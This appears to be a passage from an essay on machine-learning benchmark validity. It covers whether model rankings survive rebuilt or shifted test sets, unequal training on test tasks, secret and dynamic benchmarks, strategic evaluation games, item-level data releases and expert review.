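Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested how much of this happens in practice. They made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, uploaded at around the same time, and gave the labellers the same instructions. They then tested models from a decade of research. These are some of the ImageNet results:

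| Model | Original images | New images | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, which the researchers equate to about five years of progress, but the order hardly changed. A straight line predicts the new accuracy well:

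$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{original} - 20.2$$

By this formula, models that scored 70% and 80% on the original images would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, so a lead of 10 points grows to about 11. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. This is evidence that the drop didn't come from years of tuning models to the original test images, which should have made the newest models lose the most. Chance can't explain the drop either, since the margin of error with 10,000 new images is about one point. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

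Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles, and found no overfitting after more than five years of heavy use. On questions about text from other sources, scores fell sharply, but the models' ranking often stayed the same. Miller also offers a reason why researchers can reuse a test set thousands of times without overfitting to it. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer independent chances of a lucky score than testing a thousand models with unrelated errors.

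These results support Hardt's view of progress over a decade, but they are less useful to someone choosing between the leading models. Models keep their order easily when their accuracies range from 21% to 83%, but the order changed at the top, where only 0.4 points separated first place from fourth. A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the models is good enough. A company that needed 80% accuracy would have found several suitable models on the original test and none on the new one.

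### When the data change

A rebuilt test set is still very similar to the old one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models on familiar data with their accuracy on data that differed from it. They plotted each model as a point, stretching the scale near 0 and 100%, where scores bunch together. In most cases the points fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet test, and for 98.4% on satellite images from later years, where each model was scored on its worst region. Training a model for longer, on more data or with different settings moved it along the line.

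The fit was looser for photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, where the line accounted for 88.1% of the variation among models first trained on ImageNet and 53.6% among models that were not. The line also failed for some kinds of artificial noise, and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test tumour detection. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 95% on images from a new one. The rule seems to work when a change makes the task harder for every model in much the same way. It fails when models with equal scores rely on different patterns and the change removes only some of those patterns, as D'Amour and colleagues found with pixelated images. A deliberate attack can reverse the ranking, because adversarially trained models do worse than ordinary ones on unaltered images but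 much better on attacked ones.

*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) provides the most striking evidence for stable rankings. It introduced a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, its images were chosen from a noisy web crawl solely by the text of the surrounding captions, whereas people had carefully selected ImageNet's. When the main network designs of the ImageNet era were trained on it from scratch, they ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about as much. But because every network learned the new categories afresh, the experiment compared methods of building a model. It didn't test how a particular finished model will do on new data, which is what someone buying one needs to know.

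### Language models and unequal preparation

Every team in the ImageNet challenge had the same training images, but developers of language models choose their own training data and often keep it secret, so the individual errors $d_i$ can be large. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed and a better one has not. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that such differences in preparation may explain why one family of models seems better than another.

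To measure the effect more widely, Zhang and colleagues ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They compared each pair of rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The mean tau was 0.52, so two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training examples before testing it, the mean tau rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Among mathematics benchmarks, the mean tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

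Giving models equal practice requires suitable practice material as well as computing time and the companies' permission. Many benchmarks no longer come with training examples, and the choice of material affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on each of four collections of reasoning examples, and its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16 points.

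The researchers propose a method that needs only one example with an answer. The model first trains on that example to learn the format. It then answers the benchmark's own questions many times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that match its most common one. The choice of example changed the result by less than a point. Specialised versions of one mathematics model had led the original by 27 points on average, but that lead almost vanished once all of them had been trained this way. Versions trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage, so the method doesn't make all models equal. Rewarding the most common answer could also reinforce a model's consistent mistakes. The method also trains on the test questions, though scores were nearly as high on questions held back from training.

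Both methods measure what a model could do after extra training. That helps a developer looking for a model to adapt, but a company that will use a model as sold needs to know how it performs without that training. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both results.

### How far current rankings carry

Recent studies suggest that rankings agree less as the new test becomes less like the old one. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of problems from materials research, tests only whether the ranking depends on which problems happened to be chosen. In 10,000 random redraws from its own collection of problems, GPT-6 Astra came first 97% of the time. *SHELF* (2026) changes the test more. It ranks 24 models that help to sort books by subject, and finds a similar order on artificial texts and on two collections of real ones.

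Rankings change more when the task is different. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models typically moved six or seven places between tests of common sense and the practical tasks those tests might be expected to predict, and the top three models were mostly different. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) collects published rank correlations for agents, including 0.69 for planning tasks and −0.13 for carrying tasks out. The second figure is based on only 13 results, so the true value could be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive.

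The stability of a model's rank also depends on its position. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models under several evaluation conditions. The safest model stayed between 11th and 13th place (13th is the safest), while a model specialised in finance moved across nine places. A buyer could use such rankings to avoid the worst models but not to choose between average ones. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which compares translated benchmarks with ones written in the language itself, warns that high agreement doesn't prove validity because it may only reflect general ability.

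Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem, which Hardt traces to the theory of voting. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank over three tasks. Model A beats B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two weaker models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while B still averages 1.67, so B takes the lead even though neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this, but then the tasks on which scores vary most have the most influence.

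### Secret items and new ones

Equal practice corrects for what developers have already done, while other remedies make the test harder to prepare for. The simplest is to keep the items unpublished, as in the programme that NIST announced in July 2026. A model can't have memorised an answer that was never available. But a developer who knows that a secret test contains school word problems can still train on word problems. Secrecy also weakens as the test is used, because a company that runs its model on its own computers receives every question an evaluator sends.

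An evaluator can instead keep writing items that are newer than the training data. LiveBench updates its tasks every month from recent sources (Truong, Wang and colleagues, *Strategic Evaluation*, 2026). This protects against memorised answers only until developers train their next models, and it makes scores from different months hard to compare. Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce ImageNet's test set exactly, but models scored more than 10 points lower on the new version. If one model scores 70% in May and another scores 75% in June, the June questions may have been easier. The evaluator has to run both models on the same items to find out which is better.

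### Items chosen to defeat a model

Some benchmarks are designed to grow harder. People look for questions that the current model gets wrong, the organisers add them to the data, developers train a new model, and the search starts again. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) worked out how far this process can go. They assumed that in each round developers can reduce the error on the current data to some small ε but not to zero, and that people then find every case the model still gets wrong.

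Suppose ε is 1% and the starting data match real use. The first model is wrong on 1% of cases. The next round's data are half ordinary cases and half the first model's mistakes. Because those mistakes make up half of the data, a second model with 1% error on this mixture can get at most 2% of them wrong, so the two models are both wrong on the same case at most 0.02% of the time. A third model, trained on a mixture that also includes the second model's mistakes, shares few mistakes with either. If the three vote, the majority is wrong on at most 0.11% of cases, which is on the order of ε².

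Further rounds are not guaranteed to bring improvement, partly because each old batch of mistakes becomes a smaller part of the data. After about 100 rounds, a batch makes up only 1% of the mixture, so a model could get all of it wrong and still meet the 1% target. Shirali and colleagues prove that changing the proportions doesn't solve the problem in general. Running several of these processes and feeding their combined models into another reduces the error to the order of ε³, but takes much more work to organise.

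The proof shows that progress can stall after three rounds, but not that it always does. Simulations on two popular datasets also stalled early. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), the researchers ran 20 rounds and stopped as performance began to level off. Each round added only 550 new examples, whereas the theory assumes that people find every kind of mistake in each round.

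Wrong labels also make it harder to find a model's real mistakes. Suppose 1% of the stored answers are wrong and the model makes real mistakes on another 1% of items. If the model answers the mislabelled items correctly, half of its apparent failures are faults in the answer key. Once its real mistakes fall to 0.1%, faults in the key make up about 91% of the apparent failures, and people searching for failures will mostly collect bad items. In a random test set, the same faults would do less harm to a ranking because they tend to affect all models alike. The Max Planck Institute reports a proof that, when labellers are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect one label per item and label more items.

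### A test that developers cannot predict

Truong and colleagues consider a different problem, where the evaluator doesn't know all the tasks that matter. They model evaluation as a game in which the evaluator announces how it will choose tasks, the developer builds a model to get the best expected score, and the evaluator then runs the test. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list that leaves out some tasks, the developer has no reason to work on them. The researchers prove that no such list can guarantee the best result for society.

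Suppose half of a chatbot's users write in English and half in Swahili, but the evaluator has only English tests. If the evaluator publishes them, the developer will concentrate on English. If it keeps them private and draws one at random, a developer who thinks a Swahili test is just as likely will work equally on both languages. The method can therefore encourage work on tasks the evaluator has no tests for, but only because the developer overestimates the range of tests the evaluator has.

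In the formal result, μ is how much each task matters in real use and π is how likely the developer thinks each task is to appear. If B is the largest difference in score that any task allows, then

$$\text{loss to society} \le 4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \pi)$$

TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the developer expects English with 60% probability, TV is 0.1, and with scores between 0 and 1 the loss is at most 0.4. This guarantee is loose, and once TV reaches 0.25, the formula no longer rules out even the maximum loss of 1.

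Each round of testing also shows the developer more of what the evaluator has. If the evaluator uses k tasks per round out of a universe of N, and the developer's expectations were right at the start, the bound on the loss after t rounds is

$$4B \cdot \frac{kt}{kt+N}$$

With 400 tasks and 4 per round, the fraction is 9% after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. With 32 per round, it reaches 44% after 10. Using fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes the scores noisier. The random error is nearly three times as large with 4 tasks as with 32.

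Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators keep finding gaps, for example through users' complaints, and add tasks to fill them. In simulations of this approach based on MMLU-Pro, the loss rose at first and later fell. The worst results came from publishing many tasks and rarely updating them, which the researchers say is how many benchmarks work by default. The simulations assume that a developer has a fixed amount of effort to divide among skills, so they illustrate the theory but don't show how real companies would respond. Adding tasks is also slow, and the HELM project added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

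### Openness against secrecy

Keeping a test secret makes it harder for developers to train on, but also harder for critics to check. OpenAI and outside researchers could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because the items and fixes were public, which is also why some models had memorised the fixes. If the benchmark had been secret, its scores would have been less affected by memorisation, but readers would have had to take its owners' word that the tests accepted correct solutions.

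*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each item, the test conditions, and the model's response and score, instead of only an average. The team behind it has collected more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. With such data, an outsider can check whether models that do well on the rest of a benchmark also do well on a particular item. If strong models fail an item that weak ones pass, the stored answer may be wrong. An average can't reveal this, because a benchmark with 50 bad items can produce the same score as one with 50 hard items.

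Publishing the items also gives developers material to train on. An evaluator could withhold the questions and publish only responses and scores under item numbers, but outsiders who noticed odd results on an item would then be unable to find out why. Publishing items when they retire allows a full audit, but only after people have relied on the scores. A trusted auditor could inspect a secret test while it is in use, though everyone else would have to rely on the auditor's judgement. The best arrangement depends on whether memorised answers or faulty items are the greater danger.

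### Experts and real work

Evaluators can also give models real work and ask experts to judge the results, as METR did with software maintainers. Experts can accept a good solution that nobody anticipated and reject a bad one that passes every test. But experts are expensive, and they disagree, as the maintainers did with their own projects' past decisions.

The cost of expert review limits how small a difference such tests can detect. Suppose experts would accept 50% of one model's patches and 55% of another's. For a difference of 5 points to exceed the usual 95% margin of error, they would have to review about 765 separate patches from each model. At 20 minutes per patch, that is 255 hours of work per model, repeated for every new release. Expert review is therefore more practical for occasionally checking whether a cheap benchmark still agrees with experts than for ranking every version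 of a model.

An evaluator who applies all of these remedies still has to decide what the intended task is. In Truong and colleagues' game, the evaluator learns how much a task matters as soon as it discovers the task, but a real evaluator has to decide how much weight to give Swahili, and people will disagree. Maintainers can judge whether they would merge a patch, but somebody first has to decide that merging is the right standard. The company that wants to check invoices could commission new word problems every month, keep them secret and have mathematicians grade them, and still not know whether the model can check an invoice. To find out, it would have to decide which errors matter and how much each one costs, then test the model on invoices that contain them.
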